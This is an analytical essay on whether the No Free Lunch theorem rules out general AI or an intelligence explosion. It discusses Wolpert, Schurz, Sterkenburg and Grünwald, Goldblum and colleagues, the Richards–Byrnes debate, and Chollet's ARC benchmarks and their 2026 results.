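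Wolpert also shows that under some priors anti-cross-validation beats chance while cross-validation does worse than chance. For example, suppose there are eight inputs, the only possible functions are 11110000 and 00001111, and the training sample is the first four inputs. This world is perfectly orderly, but the labels change exactly where the sample ends. One learner predicts the more common label in the sample, and another predicts the less common one. Cross-validation picks the first learner because it has made no mistakes so far, but it gets every new case wrong. Anti-cross-validation picks the second, which gets every new case right.

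Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over priors instead of functions proves nothing, because one can ask why all priors should count equally, just as one could ask why all functions should. They also disagree with Wolpert about the burden of proof. Wolpert wants the user of an algorithm to show that the true prior favours it, while they want him to justify his uniform average before he calls all algorithms equivalent.

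Who is right depends on the claim. Wolpert doesn't need a uniform prior to say that nobody can prove one algorithm better than another without assumptions. But someone who says that general intelligence doesn't exist is making a claim about the world, and has to defend the prior behind it.

### Following the best predictor so far

The NFL theorems consider each algorithm's results separately. Comparing two algorithms problem by problem can still reveal a difference, which Wolpert calls a free lunch. For example, one algorithm might do much better on a few problems and slightly worse on many. In 2020 Wolpert speculated that such a comparison might eventually justify preferring cross-validation to its opposite.

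In *Hume's Problem Solved*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2019) bases a response to Hume on a guarantee of this kind. He accepts that nobody can show without circular reasoning that induction is reliable, but argues that meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction, is optimal. A meta-inductivist looks at how well the available predictors have done so far and relies on the most successful. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, describes the proposal as using results from machine learning to refine Hans Reichenbach's pragmatic defence of induction.

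The simplest version is to copy whichever predictor is ahead, but this can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster is wrong on odd days and right on even days, and a second does the reverse. Someone who copies the leader, or the first forecaster when they are tied, is wrong every day, although each forecaster is right half the time. Wolpert introduces the idea with a rule of this kind and overstates its guarantees.

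Schurz avoids the trap by taking a weighted average of the predictions, with more weight for predictors that have done better. A standard version of this method, for $K$ predictors and a number of rounds $n$ fixed in advance, has a total error that exceeds the best predictor's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n \ln K}{2}}$$

Here predictions can be any number from 0 to 1, and the error is the distance from the actual result, which is either 0 or 1. With ten predictors and 10,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. The bound holds for every possible sequence, including one an opponent designs to maximize the error, so it doesn't depend on the future resembling the past.

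This is consistent with the NFL theorems. Averaged over all sequences, the meta-inductivist's error is still 1/2 per round, the same as every other predictor's. On most of those sequences, the best predictor is only slightly ahead, and by luck, so matching its performance gains little.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics but thinks it doesn't solve Hume's problem. On the usual Bayesian view, one should choose the method with the lowest expected error given one's beliefs, and a guarantee about the gap between two methods doesn't change that choice. He adds that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and don't switch after every experiment, so the guarantee is weak for science in practice.

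The first objection is persuasive only to someone who already has a prior. In the lecture slides *Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2020) asks for a justification that doesn't depend on one. The guarantee has a more serious limit, since it is only relative to the available predictors. A machine that combines many methods in this way need not do much worse than the best of them, but even the best may be useless.

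Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about which prior is neutral. Schurz calls the uniform prior over sequences "maximally dogmatic" about frequencies and prefers the prior behind Laplace's rule, which treats all frequencies as equally likely. Wolpert replies that statistical physics uses a uniform distribution over patterns, not frequencies, and that thousands of experiments support this choice.

Two points weaken that reply. The physicists' distribution covers only arrangements with the same energy. In a magnet at low energy, most neighbouring atoms have to point the same way, so one atom carries information about the next. Also, someone who cites thousands of past experiments to choose a prior is already relying on induction.

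### A guarantee relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald look for a more modest justification. They draw on philosophers who deny that all inductions depend on a single principle that nature is uniform. Every induction requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all require the same one. A doctor and an astronomer, for example, rely on different regularities.

They apply this idea to algorithms. The NFL theorems cover learners that take only data as input, but many standard algorithms also need a model, which is the set of hypotheses to choose from. The user supplies the model, and with it most of the inductive bias. One can then ask whether the algorithm makes good use of the model it is given.

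Suppose an engineer writes down 1,000 possible rules for recognising spam, tests them all on 10,000 labelled messages, and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Researchers call this method empirical risk minimization. If the messages are independent draws from the same source as future ones, the chosen rule's expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

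where $|F|$ is the number of rules and $n$ the number of messages. Here that is about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. If the best rule is wrong on 5 percent of messages, the chosen one will be wrong on no more than 6.9 percent on average.

The bound grows slowly with the number of rules because the chance that a bad rule does well on the sample by luck falls exponentially as the sample grows. A few more examples therefore make up for many more rules. With a million rules, the bound is still only 2.6 points.

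By the same reasoning, an engineer who kept the rule with the most errors would end up within 1.9 points of the worst rule on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the two methods are equally justified. Both do equally badly under the uniform average because, with this much data, even the best and worst rules on the list would be wrong close to 50 percent of the time.

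The first of Wolpert's two objections to guarantees of this kind is that they usually count errors on all inputs, including those in the training sample. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this often hardly matters. If each input has 40 yes-or-no features and all combinations are equally likely, leaving out the inputs in a sample of a million changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

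The second objection is harder to answer. The guarantee describes how a method performs over many possible samples when the target is fixed, but a user has one sample and doesn't know the target. In a patternless world, as in the coin example, a rule that predicted 100 labels correctly would still get only about half of the rest right. The user can infer from the record that the rule is good only if they already gave some probability to a world with patterns.

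Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their answer still leaves the user to justify the model and the assumption about where the data come from. Those assumptions rest on earlier inductions, which need justifying in turn, and this regress leads back to Hume's problem of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also note that deep learning doesn't fit their account neatly. Large neural networks can represent almost any function, so the model alone rules out very little. Much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions.

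### Measuring the order in real data

If networks prefer simple solutions, it matters whether real problems have them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, a position paper that appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2024. They compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes; both sizes include the program needed to unpack the files. If the data had been uniformly random, the chance of compressing the reviews that far would have been less than 1 in $10^{1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$.

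Some of that compression comes from some characters being more common than others. As a check, Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the data and compressed them again. The shuffled reviews took 836.7 megabytes, more than twice as much as before, so the compressor had mostly exploited the order of the text. The shuffled speech took 9.69 gigabytes, only 16 percent more, though general-purpose compressors are poor at finding structure in sound.

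Compressible inputs aren't enough, because the NFL theorem for learning is about the labels. Images of cats are highly structured, but someone could still label them by tossing a coin. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used trained networks to compress the labels $Y$ given the inputs $X$. If a network $p$ gives the correct label $y_i$ of input $x_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, then

$$K(Y \mid X) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i)} + K(p) + \text{a small correction}$$

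The first term is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions, and $K(p)$ is the description length of the network itself. For example, 100,000 yes-or-no labels take 100,000 bits to list. If a network always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the corrections take about 15,200 bits. Goldblum and colleagues used about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits, for the code that specifies the network's design and unpacks it. The method would then save space if the network's learned settings took up less than the remaining 64,800 bits or so.

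It did save space on most of the tables of data they tried and on two standard sets of labelled images. They had balanced the classes in the tables, so the networks couldn't succeed just by guessing the most common label. They also proved a converse, that if labels are uniformly random, with high probability no classifier that is small compared with the dataset can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

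Wolpert could reply that compressible data show only that the world isn't uniform, not that any particular learner suits it. Goldblum and colleagues' next experiment bears on this. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained networks designed for computer vision on these images. Such networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which made no sense for these tables, but they still predicted well on new cases.

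To explain why, they calculated a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the training data by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the compressed network. This resembles the spam guarantee, but rules with short descriptions get a tighter bound instead of all rules getting the same one. A network that compresses to 2,000 bits after training on 100,000 examples would, with 99 percent confidence, do at most 8.3 points worse on new cases. According to Goldblum and colleagues, their bounds account for most of the networks' performance on the tables. A preference for simple solutions therefore helped far outside the field for which engineers had designed the networks.

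They measured the probability that language models assigned to number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. For instance, $(2+i) \times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. OpenAI's GPT-3 models assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, roughly as Solomonoff induction does. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to simple sequences than much smaller models did.

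A second test used the older GPT-2 models, in both trained versions and versions with random settings. Each model produced 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols. Goldblum and colleagues measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that repeats to form it.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity before training | Average complexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 | – |
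| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Goldblum and colleagues emphasise that even untrained models prefer simplicity. The effect is statistically clear in so large a sample but tiny on this measure, about 0.4 out of 98. Nearly all of the preference came from training on human text, so it is evidence that text is orderly, but not that networks match the world before learning anything from it. Repetition is also only one kind of simplicity, and Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, can't carry out many simple algorithms that need a varying amount of computation.

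Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the common inference from the NFL theorems that a person must choose the right model for each problem. They calculate that even if a program picked the best of 100 million models by their results on 20,000 test cases, the chosen model's score would probably overstate its true accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points, though their own formula gives 2.4.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) takes the opposite view of such automation, arguing that any procedure for choosing assumptions has assumptions of its own, so better methodology moves Hume's problem up a level without removing it. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the measurements, since an automatic selector can work very well in this world even though nobody can prove that it would work in every world.

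A more practical weakness of the measurements is that people choose which datasets to collect. Researchers rarely publish a dataset in which nothing predicts anything, so public collections probably make the world look more learnable than it is. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for all datasets, and that nobody can prove facts about real data mathematically. But their compression estimates are upper limits on complexity, so the data they tested may be even simpler than they could show.

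### How much of an answer an argument about AI needs

Proving from logic alone that a learning machine will succeed would require a full answer to Hume's problem of induction, which nobody has. Forecasts about AI don't need such an answer. Chollet extrapolates from the history of science to predict linear progress, and Thorstad bases his doubts on an extrapolation from falling research productivity. If the past were no guide to the future, their forecasts would be as unfounded as the ones they oppose. Hume's problem, like the theorem, applies to people as much as to machines.

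They need the same confidence that scientists already have. Wolpert himself describes cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which researchers choose between theories by how well those theories predict the results of new experiments. He observes that nobody disputes the prior behind this practice, although it has yet to be written down.

Someone who starts with very little confidence in a rule can still come to reject a patternless world. Suppose they think the rule has a one-in-a-million chance of always being right, and otherwise expect coin tosses. After 100 correct predictions, the odds in favour of the rule are about $10^{24}$ to 1. However, the same evidence fits a rule that holds for exactly 100 cases and then fails. Preferring the lasting rule also requires assuming that a break at that point is unlikely, as a simplicity prior implies. Scientists make this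 assumption whenever they expect a law of physics to hold tomorrow.

So the charge of circularity doesn't make the NFL argument against general AI sound. But an orderly world doesn't guarantee that a particular machine will succeed at a particular task. The spam guarantee held only if future messages came from the same source as the old ones. A machine that designs a new kind of computer faces cases that may differ systematically from everything in its training data. The laws of physics will be the same, but the rules the machine has learned may not apply, and only evidence about that kind of task can show whether they do.

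## Planning and invention as a different kind of task, 2022

An intelligence explosion would require machines to design things that don't exist yet. In 2022 two researchers disagreed about how many kinds of such work one machine could do. Blake Richards, who studies brains and AI at McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, thought that every system would have to specialise, partly because of the NFL theorem. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Richards had the wrong kind of machine in mind.

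### Richards's argument

In an interview with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast *The Inside View*, Richards agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that nothing can be general across all domains. He said the theorem means that no learning algorithm outperforms all others on all tasks. Each one is either good at some things and bad at others, or mediocre at everything. So if AGI means a system that is good at literally anything, he argued, there is a mathematical proof that it can't exist.

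This is correct, but "mediocre" here means no better than chance. A learner that does equally well on every possible yes-or-no task is wrong half the time on each. A person with many talents beats chance on a great many tasks and does worse than chance only on tasks that nobody sets.

Richards made a similar distinction. He said that the set of all possible tasks includes "some really bizarre stuff" that nobody needs from AI, and that there is no proof about the tasks people might want done. His intuition was that systems could be good at a remarkably wide range of those tasks, but that at some point their designers would have to choose which tasks to favor. He accepted that a range as wide as the human one is possible, since humans have it, and didn't rule out a somewhat wider one. But he doubted that one system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials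 and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. He expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation. When Trazzi asked why, he pointed to experience with trained networks such as DeepMind's Gato, which in his view transferred their learning well only to related tasks.

His claim about proteins, traffic and grandmothers therefore rests on the evidence from networks, and the theorem makes it neither stronger nor weaker. His remark about placing bets can obscure this, because it suggests that a designer who bets on proteins has less left to bet on conversation. That may be true of computing power or training data, but the theorem doesn't imply it.

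Richards used the same idea against an intelligence explosion. He argued that if an AI is very good at writing code, the AI it writes may be even better at code without being better at anything else, so there is no runaway improvement "across the board". This argument has the same problem as Chollet's, because Good's loop needs only one skill, designing better machines. Richards also accepted that a coding AI could generate other AIs that are good at other things, and a system that can produce a protein program or a traffic program on request is hard to describe as narrow.

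Richards said he would change his mind if larger versions of existing systems stopped showing "weird silly behaviors", however hard people looked for them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* suggests that this test is too strict. It argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't show a lack of general intelligence. Excellent results on one kind of test don't show breadth either. Richards's own premise also counts against his test, since it implies that anything good at some tasks is bad at others. He still held his view of AGI in a later interview. Krohn (2023), in *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines), with Prof. Blake Richards*, lists why the concept "isn't real" among the subjects they discussed.

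### Downstream tasks and an upstream skill

Byrnes answered in July 2022 with *Response to Blake Richards*. He agrees with Richards that an AI could in principle do anything a human brain can do. But he thinks the phrase "as general as a human" makes Richards imagine a fancier version of GPT or AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Such a program can do what its training prepared it for. Byrnes is thinking of a machine that can figure out how to do things it can't yet do. If someone asked it to predict protein shapes, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would start reading papers and textbooks in order to invent it.

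Byrnes then inserts the words "building a system for" before each task on Richards's list. To judge the new list, he imagines John von Neumann as a young adult with 30 years to work on each project. For protein folding, von Neumann gets a computing cluster and all the literature on machine learning, biology, chemistry and physics. For a robot that directs traffic, he gets the literature on robotics and transport, a laboratory, and money to hire technicians. For a factory that makes new materials, he gets books on chemical engineering, finance and management, and enough money to buy land and hire staff. Each time, Byrnes concludes that von Neumann might succeed.

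Byrnes describes folding proteins, directing traffic and producing chemicals as downstream tasks, and grants that expertise in one doesn't seem to help with the others. The upstream task is to work out what kind of system would do the job and then build it. He thinks upstream tasks have quite a bit in common, and suggests asking any successful company founder to list everything they have had to figure out.

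The rewording exposes a gap in Richards's argument, because one programmer might be able to write all three programs even if proteins, traffic and conversation each need their own. But it doesn't show that one programmer could, and Byrnes claims only that the idea isn't outlandish. A team built AlphaFold, which learned from protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades. A machine with the team's skill but without that data would have had to wait for the experiments. Founders are also weak evidence, because the successful ones are a selected group and usually hire specialists for much of the work.

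How much the upstream tasks overlap depends on the world. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tailcalled (2022) argues that general intelligence is possible because real problems share subtasks. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps, such as getting money or computing power. Suppose one test gives a point for every correct sum and another takes a point away. The two cancel exactly in the average over all tasks, but arithmetic is worth learning because people meet situations of the first kind far more often. If subtasks had nothing to do with one another, no skill would be useful in more than one place, so there would be no upstream skill to learn.

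A commenter replied that simplicity matters more than shared subtasks, arguing that factoring large numbers and winning at Go have no subgoals in common, yet a learner that prefers simple rules would do better at both. tailcalled answered that people use different methods for the two, apart from a common need for computing power. Whichever of them is right, the example supports Byrnes's distinction, because programs for Go and for factoring share very little, but people with much the same training in mathematics and programming can write either.

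Byrnes thinks a machine could surpass von Neumann. A machine like him could copy itself, and if it were bad at writing advertisements, it could train an AI that resembles the advertising executive David Ogilvy. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips are ten million times as fast as the brain, so a machine could think 100 times as fast as von Neumann even if it were 100,000 times worse at running calculations in parallel. It might also hold more complex ideas in working memory, though he considers this more speculative. All of these advantages multiply an upstream skill that the argument has so far only assumed.

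### A system and its tools are one algorithm

A defender of the theorem can reply that a machine that builds tools, together with all the tools it will ever build, is still a rule that turns data into predictions. The theorem therefore applies to it, just as it applies to cross-validation together with its list of candidates.

The eight functions on three inputs show that this is right. Suppose a system sees the values at inputs 1 and 2 and then builds a tool to predict input 3. If the two values match, it builds the repeater, which predicts the value at input 2. If they differ, it builds the contrarian, which predicts the opposite. Although the system chooses between two tools, its prediction always equals the value at input 1, so it is right on four of the eight functions, like every other learner.

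So building tools doesn't get around the theorem. Byrnes doesn't need it to, because the theorem allows one algorithm to do well on every task that people will ever set. But building tools does remove the separate assumption that a system can do only what its training covered. A list of the tasks a machine was trained on may therefore greatly understate what it can get done.

The rejoinder also weakens the use of the theorem to predict separate systems. If a program passed each request to the right one of the machines that Richards expected for science, robotics and conversation, the combination would also be one algorithm, and it would do everything on his list. Richards saw this possibility. He compared it to society, where some people specialise in art and others in science, and wondered how far anyone would call such a collection an AGI. Byrnes would call it one without hesitation. For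 an intelligence explosion, the label matters less than whether the collection can add new machines without human help.

A limit on resources would be a more serious obstacle than the theorem. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, suggests that people who cite the theorem often have such a limit in mind. With a fixed amount of memory, training time or money, one can probably build a specialised program that beats a general one at any given task. But the advantage could be small, and a designer with a bigger budget can combine all the specialised programs into one. Specialising also stops helping eventually, because no program can be more than 100 percent accurate at a task such as arithmetic.

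A commenter on the post describes how a chess program gains from specialising by storing work done in advance, such as a table of good opening moves. A general program that receives the rules of chess could do that work itself, store the results and then play just as well with the same resources. There are far too many possible games to store tables for them all, but the program only needs tables for the games it has to play.

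A machine that builds its own tools has to spend time building them. If a tool takes $B$ hours to build and $u$ hours per use, then $n$ uses take an average of $u + B/n$ hours each. With 1,000 hours of building and one hour per use, the average is 101 hours for ten uses and 1.01 hours for 100,000. Such a machine could therefore come close to a specialist on common tasks and still be slow at anything that comes up only once.

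A reader of Byrnes's first reply gave a more modest account of the upstream skill. In 2022 GPT could already name suitable software for working out what a protein from a horse virus does. It couldn't run the software, although language models now routinely do so. The reader suspected that general intelligence might be little more than trying methods that had worked on similar problems. He said that when he needed to do something unfamiliar, he first found training data and learned from it. Byrnes answered that whether GPT-3 counts as general is a question of definition, and that he was concerned with machines more like von Neumann.

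The reader's description still explains how a machine could take on a task that differs from everything in its training data. If the machine can recognise that this data isn't enough and collect new data, it doesn't have to guess correctly from what it already has, though collecting the new data may take a long time.

### Dice and plans

Byrnes drafted a passage on the theorem itself but cut it, because Richards doesn't confuse all possible tasks with the ones people care about. Byrnes published the passage in December 2022 as *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. In it, he asks the reader to guess a function made by secretly rolling a die once for each input. As with the eight functions, hints about the values at some inputs don't help the reader guess the rest.

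Byrnes writes that the theorem applies only to this game, which is very different from making and carrying out plans in the real world or inventing new technology. As an example of what the theorem permits, he imagines a system of AIs that does the work of all the world's researchers and prints an original scientific paper every few minutes. Its members could think a thousand times as fast as people, copy themselves, and summon several Donald Knuths for help with algorithms. The theorem does not rule out such a system, but it is also compatible with a world where no machine ever passes a school exam.

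The contrast between planning and guessing dice depends on the words "in the real world". Imagine an agent that chooses one of two actions every day and then receives a reward of 0 or 1, which may depend on everything it has done and received so far. Over two days there are ten situations for which the world has to fix a reward, two on the first day and eight on the second. That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible worlds. On average over all of them, every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions, earns exactly one reward. Over $T$ days, if there are $N$ possible worlds and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ in world $\mu$,

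$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu} V_{\mu}^{\pi} = \frac{T}{2}$$

for every policy. The agent's history gets longer every day, so it never meets the same situation twice, and each reward is a new toss of the coin. In this average, careful plans fail exactly as often as random ones.

Planning succeeds only in an orderly world, so being a different kind of task doesn't exempt it from the theorem. Yudkowsky's reply also relies on the world being orderly, and Byrnes refers readers to him for the details.

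Once the world has some order, though, planners have one advantage over predictors, because they can often choose what to rely on instead of having to answer whatever question comes up. If ten materials out of a hundred behave predictably under stress and the rest hold or break at random, someone who has to predict the result for every material will be right about 55 times in a hundred. An engineer can avoid failures entirely by building only with the ten reliable ones. Inventors can therefore succeed without understanding the whole world, as long as the parts they do understand are enough for what they want to build.

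Planning is also harder than prediction because an agent may have to make an irreversible choice before it has learned anything. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors and can never go back. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward every day forever and the right door to nothing. In the other, it is the reverse. Short programs describe both worlds, and someone who only has to predict the rewards behind a given door makes at most one mistake. But whichever door the agent chooses, it gets nothing in one of the two worlds.

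The general theory has the same gap. Solomonoff induction's total error is bounded in every computable world, but Leike and Hutter found no comparably reassuring result for agents. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable worlds, which means that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. Even a foolish policy does well in some computable world. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent will eventually act optimally in every deterministic computable world.

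*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that manages this if it looks only a limited distance ahead, but no computer can run it. The agent also succeeds only relative to the situation it has got itself into. In worlds with traps like the wrong door, nobody can guarantee that an agent's losses will stay within a fixed limit.

So planning needs more than an orderly world. Most mistakes must also be survivable, or the planner must know enough beforehand to avoid the ones that aren't. Inventors often meet this condition, since they can usually replace a prototype that breaks. It is harder to meet when a plan has to work the first time.

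### Opponents and worlds that defeat induction

One reader of Byrnes's second post thought the theorem still had a lesson for dealing with an equal or stronger opponent, which was to plan for the worst case rather than the average. Another replied that the theorem doesn't support this advice. If all functions have equal weight, every policy does equally well on average, so there is no reason to prefer caution or any other policy.

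The reply is right about the average, but the theorem can be stated without one. The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* notes that one can use an adversary instead, and calls that version "equivalent if not stronger". Culberson's adversary, for example, makes up the values as the search proceeds. Against such an opponent, the worst case happens. If a program predicts bits by a fixed rule that the opponent knows, the opponent can make every prediction wrong.

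The program can protect itself by tossing a coin that the opponent can't foresee, which makes it right half the time. It can still learn if it uses the weighted average that Schurz recommends as the odds for a random choice, with always guessing 50-50 as one of the predictors. Over a long run it should then do only slightly worse than a coin toss, even against an opponent. Whenever one of the other predictors does well, the program will do nearly as well. Planning for the worst case is therefore a good idea, but it sacrifices little accuracy and gives no reason to expect that learning will fail.

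Real opponents also have less freedom than Culberson's. A chess player can't change how the pieces move, and a spammer still has to persuade the reader to buy something. These constraints leave regularities for a learner to find.

Readers also discussed "anti-inductive" worlds, in which seeing a pattern makes it less likely to continue. Byrnes called them very strange beasts. One reader had tried in high school to write down the most unnatural sequence of bits. He began with 1, because the simplest sequence is all zeros. He then chose 0, because the simplest sequence beginning with 1 is all ones. He added another 0 to break the pattern 1010, and then got stuck. He suspected that a rule of breaking every pattern would at some point become the simplest explanation of the sequence, but he couldn't tell when.

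Another reader suggested choosing a predictor and always writing down the bit to which it assigns the lower probability, much as in Legg's proof. Suppose the predictor is Laplace's rule and the first flip is heads. The rule then predicts heads again, so the next flip must be tails. The counts are now equal, and if ties always go to heads, the sequence alternates between heads and tails forever. Laplace's rule never learns to predict this pattern, but a child could. A world that defeats one learner can therefore be completely predictable to another that is only slightly more general.

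The recipe also resolves the high-school puzzle. If a computer can run the predictor, a program can generate the sequence that defeats it, and Solomonoff induction will eventually learn to predict that sequence. No program can generate a sequence that defeats Solomonoff induction itself, so such a sequence doesn't contradict the guarantee for computable worlds.

Byrnes went too far in the other direction when he suggested that it might be possible to create an intelligence that works in any universe governed by a fixed computable rule. Legg's result shows that no predictor a computer can run works in all such universes. If working means avoiding a permanent loss, the two-doors example shows that no agent at all can do so.

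According to AISafety.info, a website with introductory articles on AI safety, a good predictor may do worse than others on random sequences and on sequences "designed to trick it". When all sequences are weighted equally, the random kind is overwhelmingly more common. Any fixed rule for predicting 100 bits gets every bit wrong on only about one sequence in $10^{30}$, and gets 60 or more wrong on fewer than 3 percent of sequences. When the rule does worse than chance, it usually does so by only a few bits, through bad luck.

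Other people can make a small part of the world anti-inductive. When traders discover a pattern in share prices, they trade on it until it disappears, so a machine that trades would keep losing the patterns it learned. Nature doesn't react to predictions. A metal bends at the same load whether or not an engineer has predicted it, so a machine that designs bridges or drugs can keep using what it has learned about its materials.

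## The dispute over the word "general", 2019–2026

The argument in Chollet's 2017 essay depended on two meanings of "general": able to solve any problem at all, and able to do about as many kinds of things as a person can. His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separated them. It still cited the No Free Lunch theorem and applied it to human intelligence too, but added that the theorem's average weights all problems equally, while the tasks of practical interest in our universe follow a very different distribution. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to the 2017 essay.

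Chollet still accepts that learning requires an inductive bias. He thinks people learn so well because they are born with useful assumptions, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish and that some things pursue goals.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalize beyond what they and their designers have met. A program that recognizes new photographs of cats after training on many others generalizes locally. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalize broadly, across household tasks. People can also handle entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with old ones. Chollet reserves "generality" for this ability within the range of human experience. He uses "universality" for a wider ability, which would cover any task that someone could practically tackle in our universe. He points out that even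 this is narrower than the theorem's "any task at all".

Chollet doesn't consider universality a reasonable goal, and he cites human limitations as evidence. People are very good at finding the shortest round trip through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest they do worse than a simple rule that picks the farthest point each time. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, find it much harder in three, and can't do it in four. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running in the savanna and can also swim, skydive and climb Everest, but they would die almost anywhere else in the universe.

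These problems have structure, yet unaided brains handle them badly, so they are better evidence of human specialisation than an average over problems with no pattern. They are weaker evidence about what people can accomplish with tools, since a programmer can have a computer search for long routes or pack shapes in four dimensions. Chollet replies that tools and collaboration make people only incrementally more general, but he doesn't measure by how much.

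Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing to those tasks. By priors he means all the knowledge built into the system, not only probabilities. In the coin example from the 2017 debate, Laplace's rule is more intelligent by this definition than the predictor with the fixed 73 percent. Laplace's rule acquires its skill from the flips, while the designer supplies all the skill of the fixed predictor.

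Enough experience can also produce skill without much intelligence. OpenAI's program Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

Under this definition, generality comes in degrees. One system can be more general than another by having a wider scope, or more intelligent by learning more efficiently within the same scope. Chollet sees no reason in principle why machines couldn't surpass people in both respects. He therefore no longer relies on the theorem to rule out superhuman machines, and his doubts about an intelligence explosion have to rest on his arguments about bottlenecks.

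Chollet's definition leaves the choice of scope open, and he calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". The scope can therefore determine whether a system that learns languages quickly and geometry slowly outranks one that does the reverse. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar weakness, because its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet rejects their attempt at a single absolute scale and takes human tasks as his scope, since researchers can meaningfully assess only those for now.

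### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure this kind of learning. In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles are meant to require only the knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

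When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Fast Company Middle East described it as a test that people can master and most AI systems can't. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the second also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

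The gap between the two scores shows how much they depend on memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6, after engineers let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories. The scores therefore describe a model together with its memory system, which is how people would use it in practice.

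These scores are strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games quickly. They don't measure intelligence in Chollet's full sense, because the count of actions leaves out everything the model learned in training. Accuracy alone is even less informative. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

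A system can also score high without being able to do anything else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, that solved about 76 percent of a public set of puzzles. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The engineers had redesigned the model around the puzzles' two-dimensional grids, so in Chollet's terms part of its skill came from priors they had built in. The same model solved only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, raises the concern that Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

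Willison's *10 posts tagged "francois-chollet"* reproduces a 2025 passage in which Chollet calls ARC-AGI-1 the most basic test possible of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He writes that failing it shows a near-total inability to adapt, while passing shows only that a system has some fluid intelligence. ARC Prize sets a much higher standard for AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra meets it.

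In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a conference talk abstract, Chollet (2025) asserted that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Astra's results don't contradict this claim as worded, because companies also train their models in other ways and let them reason at length before acting. But as a forecast for AI as a whole, the claim would have been wrong within a year. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet expected progress to come from systems that work out their own solutions to new problems, much as programmers do.

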